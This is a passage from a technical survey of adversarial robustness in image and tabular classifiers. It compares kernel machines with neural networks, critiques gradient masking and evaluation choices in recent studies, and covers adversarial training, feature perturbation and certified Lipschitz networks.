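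A kernel equals an inner product in some feature space, K(x, z) = φ(x)·φ(z). A kernel machine is therefore a linear last layer on top of the feature extractor φ. Choosing the kernel fixes φ before training, whereas a deep network learns its feature extractor.

### Gaussian, Laplacian and Matérn kernels

Let r be the L2 distance between two inputs and σ the length scale.

- The Gaussian kernel is exp(−r²/2σ²). Many papers call it the RBF kernel.
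- The Laplacian kernel is exp(−r/σ).
- The Matérn kernels form a family with a smoothness setting ν. At ν = 1/2 the Matérn kernel is the Laplacian, and as ν grows it approaches the Gaussian. At ν = 3/2 it is (1 + √3r/σ)·exp(−√3r/σ).

| Distance | Laplacian | Matérn, ν = 3/2 | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| σ | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| 2σ | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 4σ | 0.018 | 0.008 | 0.0003 |

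The Laplacian kernel peaks sharply at the training point, where its slope is 1/σ, and has a long tail. The Gaussian is flat at the training point and steepest at distance σ, where its slope is 0.61/σ. Halving σ halves the reach of either kernel and doubles its maximum slope.

A short length scale also makes the closest training points dominate. Suppose two training points lie at distances 5 and 6 from an input. At σ = 1, the closer point's Gaussian similarity is 245 times the farther point's, and its Laplacian similarity is 2.7 times the farther point's. At σ = 5, both ratios are about 1.2. A Gaussian kernel machine with a short length scale and roughly equal weights therefore makes nearly the same decisions as the nearest-neighbour rule.

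A longer length scale σ flattens each training point's contribution, but this does not make the whole classifier robust, because training compensates with larger weights. For example, if a Gaussian kernel machine exactly fits two training points one unit apart with targets of +1 and −1, its boundary lies halfway between them for any σ, by symmetry.

| σ | Similarity of the two points | Size of each weight | Slope at a training point | Margin |
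|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0003 | 1.0 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 32.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The slope changes by a factor of more than 300 while the margin stays the same. The first-order rule, which divides the score by the slope, gives an estimated margin of 0.51 at σ = 4, which is about right, and 186 at σ = 0.25. A short length scale can therefore make a classifier look far more robust than it is.

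### Robustness in feature space

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that training an SVM with a penalty on its weights is equivalent to training it against an attacker. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011) gives the two equivalent problems for a linear SVM. In the ordinary one, training picks w and b to minimise

λ‖w‖ + the sum of max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ − b)) over the training points

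In the other, there is no penalty, and an attacker moves each training point xᵢ to xᵢ − δᵢ to maximize the sum. The dual norms of the δᵢ may add up to at most λ.

The proof starts from the fact that moving one point by δ raises its hinge loss by at most ‖w‖ times the size of δ. Perturbations with a total budget of λ therefore add at most λ‖w‖. The attacker reaches this bound by using the whole budget to move a single point that already has a positive loss. Such a point always exists if no linear rule separates the classes.

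All the training points share this attacker's budget, whereas an ordinary threat model gives each point its own radius. With λ = 10 and 1,000 training points, the attacker can move one point by 10 or every point by 0.01.

With a kernel, the attacker also moves feature vectors φ(x) rather than inputs. For the Gaussian and Laplacian kernels, the distance between two feature vectors is √(2 − 2K(x, z)), which never exceeds √2, so any two very different images are about equally far apart in feature space. Most points in a feature-space ball do not correspond to any input, so an SVM that is robust to the whole ball is robust to many changes that no input could produce.

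The size of the corresponding input-space ball depends on the kernel. With the Gaussian kernel, an input change of length r moves the feature vector by about r/σ when r is small and by less than r/σ when r is larger, so a feature-space margin of 0.1 guarantees an input-space margin of at least 0.1σ. With the Laplacian kernel, a small change moves the feature vector by about √(2r/σ), so the same feature-space margin guarantees an input-space margin of only 0.005σ.

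Even the Gaussian guarantee can be loose. In the two-point example, it certifies radii of 0.18, 0.44 and 0.50 for σ = 0.25, 1 and 4, although the true margin is always 0.5. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) warns that a kernel SVM's margin is a distance in feature space, and measures robustness in input space instead.

A wide feature-space margin reduces the amount of training data needed. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, studied data that a linear rule can separate with a margin of at least the attack radius. If the margin is only just that large, the robust error of any learning method can be proportional to d/n on some datasets, where d is the number of inputs and n the number of training points. If the margin exceeds the radius by γ, one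 algorithm reaches an error proportional to Δ²/(γ²n), where Δ is the diameter of the data, and this bound doesn't depend on d. They extend this upper bound to kernels, with the excess margin measured in feature space.

### Early experiments with short length scales

Fawzi and colleagues trained Gaussian SVMs on two-class problems and searched for the shortest L2 perturbation that changed each training image's predicted class. They scaled every image to length 1 and compared widths σ² of 1 and 0.1.

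| Task | SVM | Test error | Average perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 4s and 5s | Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 |
| | Gaussian, σ² = 1 | 1.1% | 0.16 |
| | Gaussian, σ² = 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 aeroplanes and cars | Linear | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| | Gaussian, σ² = 1 | 16.0% | 0.04 |
| | Gaussian, σ² = 0.1 | 13.1% | 0.06 |

The narrower kernel did better on both measures in both tasks, but none of the classifiers was robust on the photographs. Under the hit-and-miss certificate, the nearest-neighbour rule's certified radius at a training image is half the distance to the closest image of the other class. This radius averages 0.36 for the digits and about 0.2 for the photographs, based on Fawzi and colleagues' figures. The narrower Gaussian SVM came close to it on the digits but fell far short on the photographs. The comparison favours nearest neighbours because each training image is one of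 the stored points. The SVM figures may also be too high, since a search for the shortest perturbation can miss it.

Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, show how such a search can fail. They trained two Gaussian SVMs on a toy problem with two features, with length scales equivalent to about 0.07 and 0.007. Both had perfect test accuracy. At a distance of 0.05 from a training point, the similarity is 0.78 with the longer length scale and about 10⁻¹¹ with the shorter one. With the shorter one, the score is therefore almost constant in the gaps between training points. Attacks that followed the gradient crossed the boundary of the SVM with the longer length scale, but they moved away from the other SVM's boundary or took many more steps to reach it. Extremely small similarities can also round to zero on a computer (see the discussion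 of testing).

On handwritten digits and spam email, Han and Rubinstein found an abrupt transition where a slight increase in the length scale made the attack much more successful. They recommend a shorter length scale as a defence against gradient descent. By current standards this defence is mostly gradient masking, and their own work supports this reading. For problems with several classes, they designed an attack that lowers the ratio of the top two scores, and it was more effective than lowering the top score itself. The ratio of two tiny numbers can still change quickly where the numbers themselves are nearly flat.

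### Kernel machines against neural networks

Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader comparison in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*. They cite a 2021 thesis by T. T. Wang, which found that SVMs with linear and Gaussian kernels were not robust, but they argue that kernel machines are robust when well tuned. Most of their tests use three datasets of small greyscale images, each with ten classes: FashionMNIST (clothing), KMNIST (Japanese characters) and QMNIST (digits). They compared kernel machines with a fully connected network, the small convolutional network LeNet-5 and the much larger WideResNet-28-10. For each type of model, they chose the settings that gave the highest accuracy on unperturbed validation images.

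The table gives percentage accuracy on KMNIST under L∞ attacks. Each figure is the lower of the accuracies under 100-step PGD and under APGD. None of these models had adversarial training.

| Model | Clean | 8/255 | 20/255 | 40/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 98.6 | 95.0 | 30.7 | 0.1 |
| LeNet | 95.5 | 87.3 | 57.6 | 4.1 |
| Laplacian, square loss | 92.6 | 86.7 | 69.5 | 13.5 |
| Laplacian, logistic loss | 92.3 | 85.1 | 62.6 | 12.5 |
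| Laplacian, hinge loss | 90.5 | 82.9 | 60.4 | 11.4 |
| Gaussian, hinge loss | 93.1 | 83.0 | 49.5 | 3.9 |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that kernel machines are more robust than neural networks without adversarial training. On KMNIST this depends on the perturbation radius, as the WideResNet beat every kernel machine in the table at 8/255 but fell far behind at 20/255. The evidence is stronger on FashionMNIST, where the Laplacian machine with square loss kept 66.3% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 26.9% for LeNet and almost none for the WideResNet. The difference can be larger in two-class problems. For T-shirts against bags at 20/255, Gaussian logistic regression was 70.3 points more accurate than the fully connected network.

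### The result for Gaussian logistic regression

The paper's most striking result is that Gaussian kernel logistic regression kept 73.4% accuracy on KMNIST under perturbations of 40/255, while with adversarial training a LeNet kept 28.0% and a fully connected network 20.1%. For a typical KMNIST image, the smallest successful perturbation was nearly twice as long for logistic regression as for either network.

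However, the networks were trained at a radius of 16/255 and tested at 40/255, which is 2.5 times as large. Hou and Liu's experiments showed that a network trained at a small radius can do much worse at a larger radius than a network trained at that larger radius. A fair comparison would include a LeNet trained at 40/255.

Neither the Gaussian kernel nor the logistic loss alone explains the result. With square loss, the same Gaussian kernel kept only 12.5%. With hinge loss, it kept 16.2% according to the paper's main text, or 3.9% according to its detailed results. With the Laplacian kernel, changing from square to logistic loss made almost no difference (13.5% and 12.5%).

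Tuning is another possible cause. Yadav and colleagues searched eight length scales from 0.05 to 6 and five ridge penalties for square loss, but four length scales from 0.5 to 4 and five learning rates for logistic loss. Logistic regression trains in steps, and stopping early has much the same effect as a penalty on the weights. The two Gaussian machines may therefore differ in length scale and in how closely they fit the data, as well as in their loss. Changing the loss while holding the length scale and clean accuracy fixed would separate these explanations.

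The robustness comes with lower accuracy on clean images. On FashionMNIST, Gaussian logistic regression scored 87.0%, against 90.5% for LeNet and 93.6% for the WideResNet. On QMNIST the gap to LeNet was smaller, with Gaussian logistic regression at 97.5% and LeNet at 98.9%.

Gradient masking is also hard to rule out. Yadav and colleagues checked for it with SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient by comparing the loss at pairs of nearby points in random directions. SPSA was weaker than PGD on nearly all their models, which they take as evidence against masking. But they used only 16 pairs per estimate, or 32 for logistic regression. With 784 pixels, the error in each pixel's estimated slope is five to seven times the typical slope, so SPSA is a weak attack even where gradients are useful. For the Laplacian machine with square loss on KMNIST, accuracy at 40/255 was 61.4% under SPSA and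 13.5% under PGD.

The SPSA results for Gaussian logistic regression cover FashionMNIST and QMNIST but not KMNIST, the dataset the 73.4% comes from. A quick extra test would be to run the logistic machine on the adversarial images that the Gaussian machine with square loss misclassified.

### Harder images and tabular data

The advantage of kernel machines over neural networks shrinks on colour photographs. Yadav and colleagues tested five two-class problems from CIFAR-10, such as deer against trucks. Kernel machines beat the fully connected network in four of the five, by at most 4 points. LeNet was about as robust as the kernel machines under L2 attacks and more robust under L∞ attacks. The paper has no ten-class CIFAR-10 result.

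The experiments on tabular data used an attack called CaFA, which keeps each altered record plausible, for example by keeping whole numbers in whole-number columns. The results again depend on the dataset and the type of kernel machine. At a medium attack strength, the network kept 38.1% accuracy on phishing websites, the ordinary kernel machine 36.8% and a version with a learned distance 56.4%. On bank marketing data the three scored 80.8%, 85.6% and 66.2%, and on census records 61.3%, 45.4% and 33.7%. These figures count only the altered records that met the plausibility rules, so each model's score may cover a different set of records.

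### Smoothness, length scale and ridge penalty

Yadav and colleagues also varied one setting at a time, using square loss and PGD.

Less smooth kernels were usually more robust. Among Matérn kernels with ν of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and infinity, all with the same length scale and ridge penalty, robust accuracy fell as ν rose on KMNIST, QMNIST and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. On FashionMNIST the differences were small and followed no clear pattern. The advantage of less smooth kernels is the opposite of what the feature-space guarantee suggests, since that guarantee is much weaker for the Laplacian kernel than for the Gaussian.

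With the Laplacian kernel, shorter length scales generally lowered clean accuracy but raised accuracy under strong attacks. The pattern was less regular with the Gaussian kernel. Accuracy under attack may rise because a short length scale moves the boundary towards the halfway points between training images of different classes. It may also rise because a short length scale flattens the score and makes PGD fail, as in Han and Rubinstein's experiments. Testing with PGD alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

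Small and moderate ridge penalties had little effect. Larger ones improved accuracy under strong attacks on the three greyscale image sets but lowered clean accuracy, and they did not help consistently on SVHN. The penalty shrinks each pattern in the training targets by a factor of s/(s + λ), where s is large for broad patterns and small for fine detail. With λ = 1, a pattern with s = 100 keeps 99% of its size and one with s = 0.01 keeps 1%. Once the fine detail has gone, a larger penalty starts to remove patterns that the classifier needs.

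A length scale is meaningful only relative to the distances in the data, so a common starting point is the median distance between training points. Someone who wants robustness should then choose σ and λ by accuracy under attack on validation data, rather than by clean accuracy, which these experiments used. When σ is short, the attacks should include some that do not rely on the model's own gradients.

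### Random features

A kernel machine compares each input with every training point, which is slow for large datasets. Random features replace the kernel with an approximation:

1. Draw m random weight vectors from a distribution that depends on the kernel.
2. Take the inner product of the input with each vector and pass it through a fixed wave-like function.
3. Train a linear last layer on the m results.

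The inner product of two such feature vectors approximates the kernel with an error of about 1/√m, where m is the number of features. With 10,000 features the error is about 0.01, far larger than the Gaussian similarity of 0.0003 at a distance of 4σ. Distant training points then contribute mostly random fluctuations to the score, which an attacker may be able to exploit.

For the Gaussian kernel, Yadav and colleagues found that robustness rose steadily as they increased the number of features from 10,000 to 60,000. With 50,000 features and logistic loss, accuracy on FashionMNIST was 89.7% on clean images and 42.9% under perturbations of size 8/255. The accuracy under perturbation was higher than LeNet's 26.9% but well below the 72.3% of the exact Gaussian kernel machine with the same loss.

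Yadav and colleagues present the trend as a challenge to Hassani and Javanmard (2024), who proved that having more random features can hurt robustness when the numbers of inputs, features and training points all grow in proportion. They suspect that Hassani and Javanmard's theory unrealistically assumes that the features vary equally in all directions. But the two results may not conflict, because the theory concerns adversarial training for regression, where the output is a number, while the experiments used ordinary training for classification.

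The Laplacian version showed severe gradient masking. The table gives the accuracy of one such model on KMNIST, with 50,000 features and logistic loss.

| Attack | Clean | 8/255 | 20/255 | 40/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 89.4 | 84.6 | 81.1 | 71.2 |
| SPSA | 89.4 | 30.1 | 8.6 | 8.1 |

With ten classes, guessing would score about 10%. Yadav and colleagues trace the problem to the distribution of the random weights, which for the Laplacian kernel includes some extremely large values. A weight of 1,000 on one pixel produces a wave that repeats each time that pixel changes by 0.006. At a radius of 40/255, each PGD step can change a pixel by 0.016, which skips more than two full waves, so the gradient before the step is a poor predictor of the loss after it. SPSA compares points slightly further apart and averages out the shortest waves. In Yadav and colleagues' experiments with square loss,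 the measured robustness of the Laplacian models also varied erratically with the number of features.

### Recursive feature machines

An ordinary kernel treats all input directions alike. A recursive feature machine learns a matrix M and measures the squared distance between two inputs as (x − z)ᵀM(x − z), which has the same form as the Mahalanobis distance. Training starts with the ordinary distance and repeats two steps:

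1. Fit a kernel machine using the current distance.
2. Compute the gradient g of its score at every training point and set M to the average of ggᵀ.

Suppose the score's gradients g at two training points are (3, 1) and (3, −1). The average of ggᵀ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The new distance therefore stretches the first feature by 3 and leaves the second unchanged, so features that strongly affect the score count for more in the next round.

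Learning the distance from data can raise clean accuracy while lowering robustness. Suppose two classes have centres at (0, 0) and (1, 2), and the second feature varies a lot within each class while the first hardly varies. A learned distance that ignores the second feature will make fewer mistakes on clean inputs. But an L2 attacker starting from a class centre then needs a change of only 0.5 to cross the boundary, compared with 1.12 under Euclidean distance.

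Yadav and colleagues found that more rounds generally reduced robust accuracy, particularly with the Laplacian kernel. Their results on SVHN show the trade-off for a Gaussian kernel with a length scale of 0.05:

| L∞ radius | Ordinary distance | Learned distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.6 | 82.5 |
| 2/255 | 53.9 | 56.6 |
| 4/255 | 46.0 | 36.1 |
| 8/255 | 34.4 | 21.3 |
| 20/255 | 21.3 | 9.8 |

The learned distance is better at perturbation radii up to 2/255 and worse at 4/255 and above. Anyone using this method should therefore choose the number of rounds by robust accuracy at the intended radius.

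### Adversarial training of kernel machines

Earlier methods trained kernel machines against perturbations in feature space. Yadav and colleagues instead derive a method for input-space attacks from the first-order rule, which turns the attack into a penalty on the loss gradient. This gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to the score, multiplied by the slope of the score with respect to the input. With two classes and logistic loss, the slope of the loss is never larger than 1, so training can minimise

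total loss on clean inputs + ε × the sum of ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁ + (λ/2)‖f‖²

for an L∞ attacker. Replacing the slope of the loss by its largest value makes the problem convex, which means that it has no false minima. But it also over-penalises confident predictions. At a score of 5 on the correct side, the true slope is 0.0067, so the penalty is about 150 times what the first-order rule calls for.

In the best solution, the score combines each similarity K(x, xᵢ), as in a usual kernel machine, with the derivatives of that similarity with respect to xᵢ, which have their own weights. These extra terms let training adjust the slope of the score at each training point as well as its value. For 60,000 images with 784 pixels and ten classes, the score has about 471 million weights. Yadav and colleagues use a more restricted form with 48 million weights, but it makes the problem non-convex when there are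 more than two classes.

The two-class algorithm stores a perturbation for each training point. At every step, it moves the perturbations for a batch of images along the gradient of the score and clips them to between −ε and ε. It also updates the ordinary weights to reduce classification error, and updates the derivative weights to counteract the perturbations.

This training made Gaussian logistic regression more robust. The resulting models were the most robust that Yadav and colleagues tested, as measured by the smallest successful perturbation of individual images. On KMNIST, clean accuracy was 88.4%, against 95.5% for an ordinary LeNet. Training took about 24 hours, compared with 30 seconds for ordinary kernel logistic regression and 12 minutes for adversarial training of a LeNet. The method provides no certificate of robustness, and it requires a kernel with smooth derivatives, which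 rules out the Laplacian.

### Neural tangent kernels

A very wide neural network can itself behave like a kernel machine. For small changes to its weights θ, the network's score is approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + g(x)·(θ − θ₀)

where θ₀ is the starting point and g(x) is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights. Since g(x) stays fixed during training, it acts as a feature vector for x. The inner product g(x)·g(z) is called the neural tangent kernel. Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that, under suitable conditions, training changes the weights of a wide enough network so little that the approximation remains accurate throughout.

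In that setting, comparing kernel machines with neural networks means comparing two kernels and two ways of fitting them. The networks in common use also learn new features during training, as a recursive feature machine does, so the approximation describes them only partly.

Yadav and colleagues tested Gaussian and Laplacian kernels but not a neural tangent kernel, so their results don't show how robust a wide network would be. The work they cite on the tangent kernel's robustness, by Li and colleagues, concerns wrong labels in the training data, not perturbed inputs. A direct test would compute the tangent kernel of a wide network, attack the resulting kernel machine and check whether the same perturbed images also fool the trained network.

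## Making the feature extractor stable

A prediction is guaranteed not to change if the perturbation is smaller than m/L, where m is the feature-space margin and L is the extractor's Lipschitz constant. Refitting the last layer changes only m. If an extractor can turn an input change of 0.01 into a feature change of 5, L is at least 500. Even if L is exactly 500, a last layer that doubles the margin from 1 to 2 raises the guaranteed radius only from 0.002 to 0.004.

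The experiments with last layers support the same conclusion. None of the three layers that Khan and colleagues fitted to an ordinary extractor made it robust, and Wang's distance layer added only a few points to already robust extractors.

### Robust and non-robust features

One explanation for unstable extractors is that they fit the training data better. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive when an attacker lowers y·f(x) on every input as far as the threat model allows.

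Suppose two features both have an average y·f(x) of 0.8 on clean images, but an attacker can lower the first average by 0.3 and the second by 2. Under attack, the first feature still helps, with an average of 0.5, while the second averages −1.2 and indicates the wrong class. Ordinary training does not favor the first feature, because both are equally useful on clean images.

Ilyas and colleagues first tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. For each training image x, they took another training image at random and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network produced nearly the same features for it as for x. They gave the adjusted image the label of x. Anything that didn't affect the robust network's features still came from the random starting image, so it carried no information about the label. They then trained a new network on these images without attacks.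 It classified about 85% of clean test images correctly and had just under 50% accuracy under L2 attacks of radius 0.25, where an ordinary network has less than 5%. When they used an ordinary network's features instead, the new network had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

In another experiment they picked a random target class for each image, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and used the target as its new label. To a person, about nine in ten of the labels in this training set are wrong. A network trained on it still reached about 63% accuracy on clean, correctly labelled test images. In a variant, they gave each class a fixed target, so that all dogs might be labelled as cats. The visible features then consistently predicted the wrong label, so a network that relied on them would call clean dogs cats. Accuracy was 44%, well above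 the 10% expected from guessing, so the network must have relied heavily on what the perturbations had added.

These results show that some perturbations carry real information about the classes, but not that all do. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite adversarial examples, built by Nakkiran, from which a network cannot learn anything that generalises. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) questions the division between robust and non-robust features. It hypothesises that many non-robust features respond to small details that people also see, such as a cat's whiskers. If so, a network that suppressed those features would lose information that people use too.

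*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that non-robust features transferred poorly from supervised training to methods that learn without labels. It also found that networks trained on robustified images were largely not robust under AutoAttack. The robust accuracy reported in the first experiment may therefore be too high, though this does not affect the experiments with wrong labels.

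### Features that share directions

Another explanation for adversarial examples is the network's limited width. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) start from the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. This works because most features are absent from most inputs. But the features' directions cannot all be perpendicular, so activating one feature also slightly activates others. On ordinary inputs this interference is small and the network can filter it out, but an attacker can make many small interferences add up.

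Suppose 100 features share 20 dimensions and point in random directions. The squared inner product of two directions then averages 1/20, so the squared inner products between a target feature and the other 99 add up to about 5. An attacker who uses an L2 budget of r on the target feature alone shifts its reading by r. Spreading the same budget over the other 99 features shifts it by √5·r, or about 2.2r, although each of them changes by only about a tenth of r.

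Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructs them. Making the features rarer in the training data increased superposition. Across 30 such networks, vulnerability to L2 attacks rose with superposition, except for a dip where features paired up in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition. The average overlap between features was about twice as large in an ordinary network as in a robust one.

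The evidence from real networks is less direct. Gorton and Lewis fitted sparse autoencoders to ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet at several strengths. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For the same number of active features, reconstruction error was smaller for more robust ResNets. Images perturbed with PGD also activated more features than clean images did (351 versus 126 in the last stage of the network).

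Gorton and Lewis could think of no cause for the lower error except reduced superposition. Another possible cause is that a robust network keeps less information about the image, which leaves less to reconstruct. The extra active features may also appear because the autoencoder has not learned to represent attacked images. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot change superposition directly in a real network, so they cannot estimate how much of the vulnerability it causes.

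The two explanations lead to different predictions about very wide networks. If shared directions are the main cause, a network with enough neurons to give each feature its own direction should be robust after ordinary training. If the data contain useful but fragile features, such a network should remain vulnerable. In Yadav and colleagues' tests on FashionMNIST, an ordinary WideResNet was more fragile than the much smaller LeNet. This is only weak evidence against the first explanation, because a larger network may also learn more features.

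### Adversarial training in 2026

Adversarial training addresses both suspected causes because it stops rewarding fragile features and penalises harmful overlaps. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained networks from four RobustBench leaderboards with ordinary networks. The table gives percentage accuracy for the most robust network on each leaderboard and for the best ordinary network. The last column shows how much clean accuracy, in percentage points, all the robust networks on that leaderboard lost on average, each compared with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design.

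| Dataset and radius | Clean | Robust | Best ordinary network | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ of 8/255 | 93.6 | 75.3 | 99.5 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 0.5 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 99.5 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ of 8/255 | 75.1 | 44.8 | 96.1 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, L∞ of 4/255 | 78.8 | 62.1 | 91.0 | 8.5 |

The newest network on these leaderboards dates from 2024. All four leaders use MeanSparse, a method by Amini and colleagues that edits a network after adversarial training. It replaces feature values close to their average with the average, so small fluctuations do not reach the next layer. An operation like this can also flatten gradients, so the choice of attacks is especially important when testing it.

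The average losses are approximate because, for 94 of the networks, Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary network of the same design and used a related one. For example, the top L2 network appears to beat its ordinary counterpart by 0.2 points, but that counterpart is a much smaller WideResNet. With exact matches only, the average losses are 7.9, 4.0, 14.0 and 8.5 points. The average clean accuracy of robust networks rose from 84.6% in 2020 to 91.4% in 2024 on the CIFAR-10 L∞ leaderboard, and from 60.3% to 77.4% on ImageNet.

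More training data explains part of the progress. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, but a diffusion model, a type of image generator, can supply as many more as the training budget allows. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 300 million generated images and reached 74% robust accuracy, according to Brau and colleagues. The training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues used a scaling law to predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that getting there would take about 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many. They estimated that people would also level off near 90%, because some attacks within the radius change what the image shows. This fits Tramèr and colleagues' finding that an image's true class can change within a fixed radius.

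### Perturbing features during training

Adversarial training can perturb the features instead of the input. The attack adds a vector of length at most ρ to the output of an intermediate layer, and training lowers the loss on the perturbed features. Perturbing features takes less computation because the attack needs gradients only through the layers above the perturbed one.

Training against small feature perturbations does little to stabilise the feature extractor. To first order, it adds a penalty proportional to ‖h‖, where h is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features. Training against input perturbations instead penalises the dual norm of Jᵀh, where J is the matrix that records how each feature responds to each pixel. Only the second penalty contains J, so only training against input perturbations directly discourages the extractor from amplifying small changes.

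A network can also reduce the feature penalty without becoming more robust to changes in the image. If it multiplies its features by 10 and divides the next layer's weights by 10, its predictions stay the same, but a feature perturbation of length ρ has only a tenth of the effect. Setting ρ in proportion to the length of the feature vectors prevents this.

Training on input perturbations covers the norm and radius used in training and gives uncertain protection beyond them. Training on feature perturbations covers any change to the image that moves the features by less than ρ, including kinds of change that nobody specified in advance, but for arbitrary pixel changes the guaranteed radius is only ρ divided by the Lipschitz constant of the layers below the features. As with kernel machines, most points in the feature-space ball correspond to no real input, so some of the training effort goes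 into attacks that cannot occur.

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper et al., 2024) found that training with feature perturbations usually gave better clean accuracy and better robustness to new kinds of attack than training with input perturbations. Feature perturbations are therefore worth trying when the attack is unknown, but input perturbations are the better choice for a stated Lp radius. Perceptual adversarial training combines the two ideas by perturbing pixels while limiting the distance between the activations of the original and perturbed images.

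### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

Adversarial training can make an extractor more stable, but its Lipschitz constant L remains unknown. Building each layer with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 instead guarantees the same bound for the whole network. The certified L2 radius is then the gap between the top two scores divided by √2, and takes one pass through the network to compute. In L∞ the divisor is 2, because a perturbation of size r can lower the top score by r and raise the runner-up by r.

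A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W has an L2 constant equal to W's largest singular value, the most by which W can lengthen a vector. Dividing W by this value makes the layer safe, but the layer may then shrink most other directions, and after many layers the score gaps can become tiny. An orthogonal matrix avoids this because it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to train networks with orthogonal or similar matrices:

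- Add a penalty on the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix. This keeps W close to orthogonal but gives no strict bound.
- Compute W from unrestricted parameters θ with a formula whose result is always orthogonal, such as the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ. For a 2 by 2 matrix, this formula gives a rotation whose angle training can choose freely.
- Start with an orthogonal W and let each training step rotate it slightly, so that it never stops being orthogonal.

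The activation functions between the layers matter too. ReLU, the usual choice, replaces negative values with zero, so it turns both (−1, −3) and (−2, −5) into (0, 0). Lipschitz networks often sort pairs of values instead, which leaves the vector's norm unchanged.

A known constant makes certificates possible, but their size also depends on the score gap, so training has to widen that gap. A hinge loss penalises any image whose gap in favour of the true class is below √2·ε, where ε is the intended radius. Another method subtracts an offset from the true class's score before computing the usual cross-entropy loss, so the network needs a larger gap to reach the same loss. It also divides the scores by a temperature, and raising this temperature increases certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy.

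Errors in the program that computes a certificate can make the certificate wrong. Tobler and colleagues found flaws in the reference code for GloRo, an earlier Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.4% of MNIST test images at an L2 radius of 1.58, but attacks found more adversarial examples within that radius than the certificates allowed. Certificates can also be wrong because the power method, a common way to estimate the largest singular value, approaches that value from below. If it returns 0.95 for each of ten layers whose true constant is 1, the estimate for the network is 0.60 and every certified radius is 1.67 times too large. Methods that approach the value from above avoid this error.

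### L∞-distance neurons

Bounding L2 changes gives weak guarantees in L∞. An orthogonal matrix can contain a row of d weights that are all 1/√d, which gives the layer an L∞ Lipschitz constant of √d even though its L2 constant is 1. To keep the L∞ constant at 1, the absolute weights of each neuron must add up to at most 1. The neuron then computes little more than a signed weighted average, and differences between inputs tend to shrink from layer to layer.

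Bohang Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*, replaced the inner product in every neuron with a distance. The output of a neuron is

‖x − w‖∞ + b

where w is a stored point and b is an offset. By the triangle inequality, changing every input by at most r changes this output by at most r. It does so for every neuron in the layer, so the largest change in the layer's output is also at most r. The layer therefore has an L∞ constant of 1 regardless of its width, and so does a stack of such layers. Half the gap between the top two scores is then an L∞ certificate, with no loss from converting between norms.

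The same construction fails in L2. Each neuron that computes an L2 distance has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but a perturbation of size r can change every neuron in a layer by nearly r at once. With 100 neurons, the layer's output vector can move by up to 10r, and the Lipschitz bound for ten such layers is 10¹⁰. Distances between whole vectors therefore suit L∞, where only the largest change counts, while orthogonal inner products suit L2.

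L∞ distance is hard to train with because its gradient is zero for all but one input. If x − w is (0.2, −0.7, 0.1), for example, the distance is 0.7 and only the second input affects it. Zhang and colleagues trained with Lp distances and gradually raised p, which spreads the gradient over many inputs at first and approaches L∞ by the end. A follow-up, *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2022), improved the loss and raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 33.3% to 40.1% at a radius of 8/255. The best adversarially trained network reaches 75.3% at that radius, but this was measured with attacks and is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

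### Certified L2 results in 2025 and 2026

The best recent certified results from Lipschitz networks are for L2 perturbations. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps its matrices orthogonal by rotating them at each training step. An exact rotation requires a matrix exponential, which is slow to compute. Because each step is small, *LipNeXt* approximates the exponential with a few matrix multiplications and corrects the accumulated error once per pass over the data.

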